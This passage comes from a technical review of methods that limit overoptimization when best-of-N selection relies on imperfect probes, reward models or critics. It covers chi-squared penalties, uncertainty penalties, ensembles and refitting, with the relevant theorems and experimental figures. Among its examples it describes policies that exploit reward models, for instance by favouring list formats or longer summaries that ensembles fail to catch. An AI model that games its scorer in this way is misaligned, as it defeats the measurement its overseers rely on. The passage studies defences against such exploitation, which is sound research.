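Here R is the highest possible true value and ε is the probe's root-mean-square error on the policy's ordinary candidates. The term with N in the denominator reflects the risk of never drawing a good action, and it falls as N grows. The term with √N reflects the risk of choosing an overrated action, and it rises with N because best-of-N can make any action up to N times as likely. The mean squared error of the chosen actions can therefore be up to N times that of ordinary candidates. With ε = 0.05, the √N term doubles from 0.2 at N = 16 to 0.4 at N = 64.

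C measures *coverage*, or how much of the comparison policy's behaviour the original policy already produces. To compute it, divide the comparison policy's probability of an action by the original policy's, and average this ratio over actions drawn from the comparison policy. If the original policy answers a question correctly 25 percent of the time, and the comparison policy gives the same correct answers and no wrong ones, C is 4. If the original policy is right only 1 percent of the time, C is 100. A large C means poor coverage, which hurts every selection method. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method there are cases in which the shortfall is at least a quarter of ε · √C, no matter how much the method samples.

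Best-of-N doesn't reach that limit in general. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the limit shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, the shortfall at ε = 0.01 is 0.046, compared with a limit of 0.01. Results can be better than the worst case. With independent normal errors, for example, the true value keeps rising with N, even though a fall would be consistent with the formula.

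Their remedy is to reward high scores while charging for distance from the policy. A rule of this kind chooses the distribution p that maximises

average score under p − β · distance(p, π)

where π is the original policy and β sets the price. If the distance is the KL divergence, the answer is the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches with unlimited sampling, where λ = 1/β. Huang and colleagues use the *chi-squared divergence* instead:

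distance = ½ · average over the policy's candidates of (p(a)/π(a) − 1)²

The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence matters most for rare actions. If the policy takes an action once in a million attempts and the new distribution takes it 10 percent of the time, the KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, slightly less than for best-of-7, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence is about 5,000, compared with 1.4 for best-of-7. It also directly bounds the average error of the chosen actions, which is at most ε · √(1 + 2 · chi-squared divergence). Kwa and colleagues' result that a small KL divergence permits almost unlimited exploitation of heavy-tailed scores relies on such rare actions.

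With the chi-squared penalty, the best distribution is

p(a) = π(a) · max(0, (score(a) − c)/β)

where c is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, where a KL penalty would make it grow exponentially. The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this distribution as follows:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
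2. Find the threshold c at which the weights wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c)/β) average 1.
3. Go through candidates one at a time and accept each with probability wᵢ/M, where M = (R − c)/β is the highest possible weight. Carry out the first one accepted.
4. If the algorithm accepts none of them, carry out one extra random candidate.

For the three candidates in the soft-choice example, β = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.55 and weights of 1.75 for A, 1.25 for B and 0 for C. The rule draws in proportion to these weights, so it would pick A 58 percent of the time and B 42 percent. The average true value is 0.51 if A is overrated and 0.86 if it isn't, so in this example the rule does better than soft choice with λ = 2 in both cases.

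*Rejection sampling*, which accepts or rejects candidates one by one, also needs far fewer candidates with the chi-squared penalty than with a KL penalty, roughly R/β instead of e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 instead of 22,000. Beyond that number, more candidates don't make the selection any stronger, so β controls how cautious it is, and the number of candidates, N, controls only how well the algorithm approximates its target. However, β is a new setting to tune, and its ideal value, ε/√C, depends on two quantities that an engineer usually doesn't know.

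Huang and colleagues tried this on language models with pools of 20,000 answers per question. The table shows how much selection changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, in percent, with N = 8,192:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
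| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

The margins of error are about 1. The penalty turned a clear loss into roughly no change with the weakest scorer, and made little difference with the two largest. On two other problem sets, MMLU and MATH, it did better in six of eight comparisons, but the margins of error were about 4 to 6.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the researchers picked the best β for it but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. With OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, so a smaller N would have avoided the loss. Their theory also predicts little difference between the two methods on these tasks. When every answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor, and best-of-N with a well-tuned N then has nearly the best possible guarantee.

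### The case for ordinary best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, made best-of-N look worse than it is. People usually train and test reward models on comparisons between two answers, so Sriraman and Block judge a selection rule by its *win rate*, the probability that its choice beats a fresh sample from the policy, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error as the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order.

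By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse. The two standards give different results because of rare, very valuable actions. Missing them can greatly lower the average reward but barely affects the win rate, since the policy seldom produces them in a comparison.

When a robot can only succeed or fail, the two standards agree. If the selector succeeds with probability p and the policy with probability q, the win rate is ½ + (p − q)/2, so whichever rule has the higher success rate also has the higher win rate. The standards can disagree when some outcomes are much worse than others. A selector that usually saves a few seconds but occasionally breaks the robot's gripper could have a high win rate despite the damage.

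Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N still causes overoptimization, and they propose a simpler remedy than the chi-squared penalty. Their rule samples N candidates, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and picks one of those at random. With N = 64 and M = 4, it picks from the top 16. No action becomes much more than M times as likely as under the original policy. With M fixed, sampling more candidates only brings the rule closer to sampling from the top 1/M of the policy's distribution by score.

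For large N, this rule's gain over the unaided policy is the tail excess of the top 1/M of scores, so one can use the same labelled pools to check whether it will help. The method depends on a good choice of M. In the 1 percent example, the success rate approaches 96 percent with M = 4, which is better than best-of-N at any N. With M = 100, it approaches zero because the top 1 percent contains only overrated failures.

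### Adapting to the spread of scores

Tuning on outcomes is expensive, so it would be convenient to read the right amount of caution from the scores themselves. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do this separately for each prompt. They give each candidate the weight

wᵢ = (1 + (α − 1) · scoreᵢ/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

and draw one in proportion to the weights. (Their λ works the opposite way to the one in soft best-of-N, so a larger value means gentler selection.) As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2 they grow only linearly with the score, as under a chi-squared penalty.

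To set α, the algorithm takes the K highest scores and measures how tightly they crowd towards the maximum possible score of 1. This uses the *Hill estimator*, a standard tool for studying extremes:

κ = average over the top K of ln( (1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − scoreᵢ) )

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a reference value. Suppose the five highest scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. With K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1, κ is 1.17 and α is 1.92, which is close to full caution. For scores of 0.24, 0.23, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, κ is 0.03 and α is 1.24.

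In tests with up to 1,024 answers per prompt, Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline of ordinary best-of-N. Two problems limit its use with probes. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates, and most probe experiments have used fewer. (They set K to the square root of N, so with 16 candidates it rests on only four scores.)

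The other, more basic problem is that Best-of-Tails uses "heavy tail" to mean that many scores lie close to the maximum, which isn't the same as heavy-tailed error. In an easy situation, an accurate probe gives many candidates the high scores they deserve, and the method becomes unnecessarily cautious. A probe that badly overrates one candidate in a hundred may produce no such cluster of high scores. Gui and colleagues didn't test Best-of-Tails, but they had poor results when they tried to predict harm from the spread of the top scores, which suggests that this weakness is real.

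### When the policy prefers the worse action

One objection to all these restraints is that staying close to the policy seems to sacrifice the probe's main advantage. A probe is most useful where the policy prefers a worse action, as it did in over a third of the grid situations that Luo's group studied.

The restraints measure distance from the distribution the policy samples from, not from its most likely action. In the drawer example, the arm reaches from the left 75 percent of the time and succeeds on 40 percent of those attempts, while reaching from the right succeeds 80 percent of the time. Always reaching from the right reverses the policy's usual choice, yet its KL divergence from the policy is only ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Four samples include at least one reach from the right 68 percent of the time, so a probe that ranks the two sides correctly raises the success rate from 50 to 67 percent.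 With 11 samples, the rate reaches 78 percent, close to the maximum of 80.

A limit on selection can still be too tight. If no action may become more than twice as likely as it was under the original policy, the arm can reach from the right at most half the time, and its success rate can't exceed 60 percent.

The objection applies fully to rules that do penalise distance from the top choice. One such rule adds β · ln π(a) to each candidate's probe score and picks the candidate with the highest total. In the drawer example, it picks the left side whenever β exceeds 0.36, however many samples are drawn from the policy. Sampling already favours actions that are more probable under the policy, and this rule counts that probability again.

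The objection also holds when the better action is rare. If the arm reached from the right only 1 percent of the time, 16 samples would include such a reach 15 percent of the time, and always choosing it would give a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original policy. A limit based on distance from the policy restricts a rare good action as much as an equally rare overrated one. Telling them apart requires evidence about how reliable the probe is for each action, such as the probe's uncertainty.

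How often the policy's samples include the better action is therefore an empirical question. In WebShop, Luo and colleagues compared only products that the model had chosen in its samples, so sampling could find the improvements they report. But they kept only pages where the samples contained at least two different products, and on the other pages best-of-N would have had nothing to choose between. In the grid, their readout scored all four moves, however unlikely the policy was to make them, so the result doesn't show how many samples it would take to find the better move.

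### Small corrections to a robot's movements

A robot can also gain a lot from very small departures from its policy. *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) adjusts the output of SmolVLA, a robot policy with 450 million parameters, as it generates each movement. The policy starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a plan of 50 successive actions. At every step, a separate critic with 2.7 million parameters computes which small change to the plan would most raise its estimated value. The system limits the length of this correction to 1, divides it by β = 2, and applies it.

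The researchers trained one critic per task on just 40 recorded attempts. In 240 attempts per method on a physical robot, the average success rate over six tasks rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. On three of those tasks, with changed lighting or an extra object in view, it rose from 34.2 to 49.2 percent.

On the three tasks where this was measured, the final plan typically differed from the uncorrected one by only 3 to 5 percent of the distance between two ordinary samples from the policy, so by this measure the robot stayed very close to its usual behaviour.

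But even small corrections could lower success. When Yang and colleagues replaced the critic's direction with a random one and kept the same limits, success was 13.3 points lower than with the uncorrected policy, while the real critic raised it by 25.0 points on the same tasks. Success also fell by 21.3 points with a critic that lacked the camera features and by 17.5 points with one that lacked the robot's position. One possible reason is that a random change to 400 numbers makes the movement jerky, unlike the policy's own samples. Best-of-N avoids this particular risk because it only executes complete plans that the policy produced.

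### What has been tried with probes

Almost all of the evidence for these restraints comes from reward models or separate critics.

| Method | What an engineer has to set | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on N from held-out outcomes | N | Reward models |
| HedgeTune | N, λ or μ | Reward models |
| Soft best-of-N | λ | Reward models and a robot verifier |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | Reward models |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Reward models |
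| Random pick from the top N/M | M | Mathematical proof only |
| Best-of-Tails | λ, κ₀ and K | Reward models |
| Guided Action Flow | β | Separate robot critic |

Two of the probe experiments come close to testing whether limiting selection repairs overoptimization. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* uses a random draw, which is a form of soft choice, and Yeung and Ramaswamy stop at the first sufficiently promising answer, which reduces sampling. Neither experiment started with a probe that was making results worse, so neither could show a repair.

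A cap on N, Best-of-Poisson and the random pick from the top N/M should carry over to probes most easily because they use only the ranks of the scores. Soft best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism and Best-of-Tails also depend on the scale of the scores, so an engineer would have to retune them whenever a refitted probe spreads its scores differently. Tuning any of these methods requires outcomes for several candidates from the same situation, but the recordings used to fit a probe usually contain the outcome of only one, the action the policy took.

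## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An uncertainty penalty lowers each candidate's score in proportion to its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *pessimism*. Unlike a limit on distance from the policy, it can leave a rare action's score mostly intact if that score is based on good evidence.

### The uncertainty of a linear probe

For a probe fitted by ridge regression, the pessimistic score is

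w·h − κs, where s² = σ² · hᵀ(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹h

H is a table of the training hidden states with one row per example, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the recorded outcomes, λ is the ridge penalty and I is the identity matrix. The engineer chooses κ, which sets how heavily uncertainty counts. (The formula omits the constant b.)

In words, s is large when a candidate's hidden state lies far out in directions along which the training examples hardly varied. If the directions vary independently, the formula becomes a sum:

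s² = σ² · Σⱼ hⱼ² / (n·vⱼ + λ)

Here hⱼ is the candidate's distance from the training average along direction j, vⱼ is the variance of the training examples along it, and n is the number of examples. For example, suppose n = 1,000, λ = 10 and σ = 0.5, which is the noise in a yes-or-no outcome when success and failure are equally likely. A candidate 2 units from the average along a direction with variance 1 has an s of 0.03. If the variance is 0.001, the same distance gives an s of 0.30.

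Suppose candidate A scores 0.80 with s = 0.25, and B scores 0.70 with s = 0.05. At κ = 1, their pessimistic scores are 0.55 and 0.65, so B wins. A wins if κ is below 0.5. When all candidates are equally uncertain, the penalty doesn't change their ranking, as with shrinkage.

A short proof shows why subtracting uncertainty can help. Suppose every candidate's true value lies within κs of its score. Then

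V(chosen) ≥ pessimistic score of chosen ≥ pessimistic score of best ≥ V(best) − 2κ·s(best)

With an uncertainty penalty, the loss from a wrong choice depends only on the probe's uncertainty about the best candidate. With ordinary best-of-N, the loss can also grow with the probe's uncertainty about the candidate it picks, which may be the most uncertain of all. The assumption that all N candidates fall within range gets harder to meet as N grows. With normal errors, it requires a κ of roughly √(2 ln N), or 2.4 for 16 candidates and 3.7 for a thousand.

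Computing s for a candidate takes far less work than generating the candidate. With 4,096 entries in the hidden state, the inverse matrix has about 17 million numbers, and each candidate requires one multiplication by it.

The formula uses the training hidden states and the noise level of the outcomes, but not the outcomes themselves. A probe trained on systematically wrong labels would therefore get the same s as one trained on correct labels. The formula also assumes independent examples. If a robot probe learns from 200 successive moments of one attempt, they share one outcome, and counting them as 200 independent examples makes s too small.

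The candidates in one situation share much of their hidden state, and uncertainty about that shared part is irrelevant to choosing between them. Subtracting the candidates' average hidden state from each h before computing s removes the shared part.

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) describes a more elaborate replacement for a linear probe, a layer that keeps a probability distribution over its weights and stores their uncertainty in a single matrix. On features from the largest version of an image network, the layer gave higher accuracy and better probabilities than two alternatives on all five probing tasks. None of the tasks involved choosing actions, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty is good enough to guide that choice.

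### Several probes instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of scorers that rate the same candidates. Disagreement among them indicates uncertainty, but only if the scorers differ. For large neural networks, changing the random seed is enough, because it changes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A probe fit by ridge regression has exactly one solution for a given dataset, so changing the seed has no effect. Engineers can fit each probe to a different random resample of the recorded attempts or to a different layer of the policy.

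The simplest rule is to average the scores. For J linear probes on the same hidden state,

(1/J) Σⱼ (wⱼ·h + bⱼ) = w̄·h + b̄

where the bars mark averages. The result is just another linear probe. It may be more accurate than its members, since some of their random errors cancel, but it can't respond when they disagree about a particular candidate. If the probes read different layers, their average is a linear probe of those layers' hidden states joined end to end. Only a rule that uses the disagreement adds a safeguard:

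| | Scores from three probes | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The mean picks A, and the other two rules pick B. With five members whose scores vary normally, the minimum lies about 1.16 spreads below the mean, so it works much like a penalty with κ = 1.16. Using the minimum requires no tuning, but the effective penalty increases as the ensemble grows.

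Resampled probes can make similar predictions for an unusual candidate without those predictions being reliable. Ridge regression gives very little weight to a direction along which the training examples hardly vary, and it does so in every resample, so the predictions all barely reflect what is unusual about the candidate. In the numerical example, the resampled probes' predictions for the candidate with s = 0.30 would have a spread of only about 0.09.

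One remedy is to give each member a fixed random function and fit only the remainder. Where there are enough data, the fitted part cancels the random part, and elsewhere the random parts keep the members' scores apart. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, added ten such linear components to the last hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter value model, which they fine-tuned along with them. They used it to guide the kind of step-by-step search that had lost its advantage in their earlier work. The table shows how often at least one finished solution to a GSM8K problem was correct, in percent:

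| Solutions produced | Repeated sampling | Ordinary search | Search with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

This search drew a random value for each partial solution from the range its components suggested, and kept the ones with the highest draws. This gave uncertain candidates a chance of surviving, whereas a penalty would have lowered their ranking. That helped when the search kept 8 or 16 paths, enough to risk a few on uncertain candidates. With one path, it did 7.6 points worse than the ordinary search. Best-of-N also selects a single candidate, so there is more reason to avoid uncertain ones.

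### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a setup modelled on Gao's experiments. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true values, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five small reward models, trained on identical data and differing only in their random seeds. Best-of-N chose from up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the training labels.

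With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final result over the average single model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum score or applying an uncertainty penalty showed no overoptimization in either case. Optimizing the mean score still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, which fits the argument that averaging alone is a weak safeguard. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

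Their penalty subtracted a multiple of the variance (the square of the spread), and most reasonable multiples worked well. Those multiples don't carry over to a scorer with a different scale. In the table of three probes, subtracting half the variance lowers A's score only from 0.75 to 0.72, so A still wins. If all the scores were ten times larger, the variances would be a hundred times larger, and B would win.

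Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

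The models disagreed much more about the answers that selection favoured. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same selected answers.

The researchers then built ensembles of five and chose among up to 64 summaries. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the unaided policy, according to a larger reward model:

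| Scorer (3 billion parameters per model) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five models from separate pretraining runs, averaged | 90% |

A separate language model not trained on these preferences also rated the separately pretrained ensemble's choices highest on this task. Unlike in Coste's experiments, averaging the ensemble's scores worked about as well as the more cautious rules, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Coste and colleagues searched through nearly 200 times as many answers, which would give a badly overrated answer many more chances to appear.

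Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that no rule for combining scores could remove. When they trained policies against the ensembles, one policy wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only 8 percent of the human-rated answers had that format. Another policy's summaries doubled in length. A policy rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the ensemble members favoured these changes, so their scores did not reveal the errors. Training optimizes the score much harder than best-of-N does, but selection from a large pool can favour the same features.

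Eisenstein and colleagues also point to a technical problem with taking the minimum of the members' scores. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for one prompt without changing its predictions. If one member's constant is very low, that member supplies the minimum for every answer and alone determines which answer is chosen. They trained their models to keep these constants small. For probes fitted to differences between candidates, subtracting each probe's average score in the current situation solves the same problem.

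### Errors that all members share

A simple model explains why agreement can mislead. For each candidate, write the error of member j as

error = g + uⱼ

where g is common to all members and the uⱼ are independent of it and of one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive two results:

variance of the average score's error = Var(g) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

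Adding members shrinks the second part of the error but not the first. Disagreement between members does not depend on g, so they can agree almost perfectly and still share a large error. If any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then J members are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2.

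We can't determine g from the scores alone. Suppose every probe overrates polished answers by 0.2. The scores would be the same if polished answers really were better by 0.2, so distinguishing the two cases requires measuring outcomes.

Noise in outcomes can also look like an error shared by the ensemble's members. If an engineer calculates errors by subtracting a single success or failure from each score, the luck of that trial enters every member's error. Afrin and Shihab's solution requires two independent measurements of quality, which for a value probe could mean carrying out each candidate twice from the same starting point. The covariance between the errors from the first trial and those from the second estimates the real shared error, because luck in one trial is unrelated to luck in the other.

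*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for training. As an averaged ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches the true reward it would get if trained on the members' expected score, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of members. Any bias in that expected score remains however large the ensemble gets.

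Probes of one policy read the same hidden states and often learn from the same recordings, so they probably share much of their error. Evidence from reward models with several linear outputs is mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three linear outputs on one shared network achieved about the same true reward as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate adjustments inside the network were harder to exploit than ensembles of linear layers.

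Probe ensembles have had little testing. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a language model on preferences chosen by probes, then checked whether other probes could still detect toxic answers. They could, with an AUROC of 0.994 when ten averaged probes had chosen the preferences and 0.938 when a single probe had, but each figure comes from only one run.

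### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Uncertainty can also be estimated from how unusual an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues do this with a second network:

1. Take a hidden state from an inner layer of a fixed reward model.
2. Train a smaller or simpler network to predict that hidden state, using ordinary answers from the policy.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared prediction error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward score.

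The predictor should be accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. It can be trained without labels for whether the answers were correct. The method penalises individual answers, whereas InferenceTimePessimism limits how far the whole distribution of choices can move.

The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512, in percent:

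| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, although its figures include a drop of 1.5 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the combination still lost 7.5 points.

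On both harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This reward model made the choices worse there, so giving it less weight improved the results. The result doesn't imply that familiarity is a good measure of quality in general.

Part of the gain may also come from formatting. The instructions specified a format for the final answer, and the researchers' examples include long answers that ignored it but that the reward model scored highly. The researchers note that on easy problems, where most answers are right, the penalty alone at least removes wrongly formatted ones. The comparison methods did not include a simple format check, which might have produced some of the same gain.

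Surprisingly, the predictors that reproduced the hidden states most accurately gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4 and 80.2 percent) than simpler ones (81.3 to 82.2 percent). A very good predictor also does well on strange answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. Predicting the output of a random network, the standard version of this technique in reinforcement learning, barely helped, reaching at most 74.9 percent at N = 512.

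### A theorem and its assumptions

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution can beat best-of-N in an idealised case where the hidden states are normally distributed and true value is a linear function of them. The scorer has the right weight on every direction present in its training data, and its only errors come from wrong weights on directions that were absent.

Plain best-of-N then captures the same share of the best possible gain at every N:

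share = 1/√(1 + σ_e²/σ_V²)

This is the correlation ρ from the normal model, which is 71 percent when errors and true values have equal spreads. If the penalty measures how far a candidate goes in the absent directions, the average loss stays below a fixed limit as N grows. The best possible gain keeps growing, so the captured share approaches 100 percent.

In this setting, ordinary best-of-N never gets worse with more candidates, so the theorem guarantees faster improvement but doesn't cover a reversal. That improvement may also appear only at an enormous N. With a single absent direction, the penalty can cancel every overestimate exactly. With 1,000 absent directions of equal variance, all candidates lie about equally far out, and a penalty of the same strength mostly subtracts the same amount from each. The small remaining differences act as extra noise. For equal spreads, they lower the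 captured share from 71 to about 63 percent at any practical N.

A ridge probe also errs differently from the scorer in the theorem. It gives zero weight to a direction absent from its training data, so it can't overrate a candidate for moving in that direction, though it can miss the direction's real effect on the outcome. The risk of overrating comes from directions along which the training data varies only slightly, because chance can produce a wrong weight there.

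### When the penalty misses or misfires

In the earlier example with one overrated failure in a hundred, a penalty helps only if those failures have a larger s than the successes. If s is the same for both, the penalty doesn't change their order and the reversal remains.

A shortcut that is present throughout the training data produces this failure. In the Countdown experiment, stock features of careful reasoning varied among the original policy's answers and correlated with correctness. The training data vary widely along such a direction, so s is small. Every resample contains the same correlation, so the members of an ensemble also agree. A wrong answer in this style would get a high score and little penalty. A penalty could even make selection worse by removing less familiar answers that the probe scored correctly.

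**Unfamiliar good actions.** Rare actions have large uncertainties whether they are good or bad. The arm in the earlier example succeeds on 80 percent of its reaches from the right and 40 percent from the left. If the probe scores both sides correctly and 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts came from the right, s is about 0.16 for the right and 0.02 for the left, and the arm still reaches from the right for any κ up to 2.8. If only one of 100 attempts came from the right, s for that side is 0.5, and κ = 1 is enough to make the arm reach from the left. More recordings of rare actions would therefore let an engineer use a stronger penalty without rejecting the good ones.

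Rejecting some good candidates costs less when there are many to choose from. In the example with overrated failures, suppose a penalty pushes all of them to the bottom, but takes half of the successes with them. The success rates are then roughly:

| N | No penalty | Penalty that also rejects half of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 48% |
| 16 | 85% | 93% |
| 64 | 53% | almost 100% |

No single value of κ suits every task. When Yu and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on GSM8K from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2 percent to 81.0 percent at a weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8 percent at 1. On the two harder sets, the penalty alone beat the combination they used.

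An engineer can also use the labelled pools that help set N to set κ. Every candidate in a pool already has an outcome, so the engineer can re-rank the candidates for each κ without executing them again. The κ that looks best will do so partly by luck, so a fair estimate of its success rate requires situations that weren't used for tuning.

### Refitting on the probe's own failures

Instead of lowering scores that might be wrong, an engineer can find out which ones are wrong and correct the probe. This takes a cycle of four steps:

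1. Sample many candidates in each of a range of situations and score them.
2. Carry out the highest-scoring ones and record the outcomes.
3. Add these examples to the training data and fit the probe again.
4. Repeat with fresh candidates, since a different group may now be overrated.

Checking top-ranked candidates finds mistakes much faster than checking random ones. In the 1 percent example, 100 random candidates contain one overrated failure on average, while 100 best-of-64 winners would contain about 47.

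A few new examples can make a large difference in a direction that the training data hardly covered. For the candidate with s = 0.30, ten new examples at the same position would lower s to 0.14, and a hundred to 0.05. Refitting on them would also move the score towards the real success rate, so it could correct a shortcut that a penalty can't detect. For example, adding wrong answers in a polished style would reduce the weight the probe gives to polish.

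The new data should include the top-scored successes too. If the engineer adds only failures, the probe learns to give low scores to whatever earned a high score before, including the features that predict success. If no linear function of the hidden states separates the overrated failures from the successes, a linear probe can lower the scores of one group only by lowering those of the other, however much data is added.

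Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar answers partly because they doubt that anyone could list all the ways of exploiting a scorer. Best-of-N with a fixed policy is easier to handle than training, because the policy doesn't adapt to each correction. The engineer has to fix only the scoring mistakes that appear among the policy's samples at the planned N.

There is little direct evidence. The closest is the flow language model experiment, in which refitting helped, but that experiment used a separate critic for training. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if the reward models kept learning from fresh labels.

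Wehner and Fritz did refit probes, though on ordinary samples from the trained model and not on top-scored failures. Their results only partly support their conclusion that retraining restores accuracy and makes ensembles largely unnecessary. When they fine-tuned the model with a probe-based penalty, new probes reached AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973, versus 0.943 to 0.947 for older probes that were not used in the training. But new probes did slightly worse than older ones after preference training with one probe (0.926 versus 0.938), and much worse after preference training with a text classifier (0.770 versus 0.866). Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.
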